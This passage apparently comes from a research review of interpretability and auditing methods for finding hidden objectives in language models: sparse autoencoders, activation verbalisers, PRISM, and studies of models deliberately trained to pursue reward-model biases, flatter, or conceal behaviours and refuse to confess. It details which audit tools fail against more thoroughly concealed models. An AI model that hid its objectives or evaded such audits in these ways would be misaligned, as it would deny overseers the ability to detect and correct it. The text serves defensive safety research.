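The same researchers returned to the game with the fictitious Oxford study. This time they trained the autoencoder on generic text, and some of the auditing agents had no access to the model's training data. According to Anthropic, these agents found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations of the model's activations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

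This is an advance over finding the documents, though most attempts still failed. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer might have to train an autoencoder for each of several layers, which takes a lot of compute.

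The verbaliser might also have recalled the fictitious study instead of reading it from the activation, because it began as a copy of the audited model and so had the study in its own weights. The failure at the later layer counts against this, since a verbaliser that mentioned the study regardless of its input should have mentioned it there too. A more direct test would be to give the verbaliser activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the study.

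An agent won if its report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Even a perfect reading of that knowledge would not establish the model's objective, because a model could know what reward models score highly without aiming for high scores. This model may already have been in that position after the first stage of training, before it learned to act on any bias.

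### Instructions a model receives and instructions it follows

PRISM, another method from 2026, aims to recover a complete list of the instructions represented in a model's activations. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained it to read the activations at the last 128 tokens of an answer and write the instructions as bullet points. They rewarded it for coverage, meaning the share of the real instructions that it recovered, and penalised invented ones:

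reward = coverage − 0.4 × (share of bullets that are invented) − length penalty.

If a prompt contains four instructions and PRISM lists three of them plus one it made up, its reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. The list has a reasonable length, so the length penalty is zero.

One test used prompts that gave the model a harmless role, a covert goal and instructions to conceal that goal. PRISM recovered the covert goal in 84.4% of cases, compared with 55.6% for GPT-5.5, which saw only the model's answer, and 43.6% for the best earlier method for describing activations.

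However, these goals were in the prompt, not in the weights, and PRISM's reading depends partly on the model's access to the prompt. Gressel and colleagues kept the answers fixed but prevented the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while recording the activations. Coverage of all the instructions in the covert-goal prompts fell from 64.6% to 32.8%.

PRISM's clearest limitation is that it reports what a model has been told to do, whether or not the model is doing it. In a test on 1,500 harmful prompts, the model never complied, but PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose training future versions on labels that record which instructions the model followed, refused or ignored.

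### Whether planted objectives resemble unintended ones

All these methods are better at identifying a model's objective than at locating where the model uses it to score outcomes. Whether they could identify an unintended objective at all depends on how closely it resembles the planted ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a more thorough procedure.

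Averaged over tools, an AI agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from examples and had the more thorough concealment training. Tools that use activations helped with the easiest group, but on average did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with the more thorough training. The best tool overall had another model write many different openings for the audited model to continue. It didn't use activations, and it raised the success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%.

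Results vary this much within one study, so it is risky to generalise from a single planted model. Methods that produce text may do especially well on the model with the fictitious study, because it learned its objective from written descriptions. A goal such as "go right" in CoinRun was learned from reward alone, and a model that learned something similar might be unable to put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about a model that cannot describe the trigger for its own hidden behaviour, even though other techniques can detect it.

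More realistic training seems to make planted behaviours harder to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 small models with seven techniques. Models that learned the behaviour during a normal post-training stage were often less readable than those that learned it in a separate stage afterwards. Large differences remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour, so weaker learning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Minder and colleagues mixed in web text, by contrast, the less readable models had also learned the behaviour less well.

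*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted objective keeps its general abilities and produces natural reasoning and activations, as well as showing the intended behaviour. These checks would catch some artefacts. They could not establish that the model stores its planted objective the way a model would store an unintended one, because nobody yet knows how language models store unintended objectives.

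Researchers can instead let the wrong objective develop without specifying it, as it did in CoinRun, and identify it afterwards from behaviour. They could do this with a language model by training it on varied tasks with a grader that has a known flaw. They would be less certain what the objective was than if they had planted it, but it would have formed more naturally.

### From the content to the location

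Even if these methods only name an objective, they can help locate it, because anyone who knows what the objective is can write the labels that the search needs. An auditor who suspects that a model pursues high scores from reward models can collect pairs of equally good answers that differ in a feature the model associates with those scores, such as recipes with and without chocolate. The auditor can then use a probe to look for a direction in the activations that separates the answers associated with higher scores from the others.

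The model with the fictitious study would suit this well. Researchers could fit the direction on some of its biases and test it on the rest, including the five it never learned to act on. A direction that represented only chocolate would fail on advice about doctors, whereas one that represented expected approval should work on both. Editing activations along the direction should then change which answer the model prefers, as Gilg and colleagues did for pairs of tasks. Researchers could also use more invented documents to convince the model that reward models penalize chocolate. If the direction represents expected approval, its readings for the two recipes should then reverse.

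This plan depends on identifying the right objective, and it could fail if the model has no shared score and instead learned each bias separately. It would also need a control, because a model can encode which responses reward models score highly without pursuing high scores. The model from the end of the first training stage could serve as that control. A probe for expected approval might succeed on both versions, but if only the fully trained version pursues approval, editing the probe's direction should change only that version's choices.
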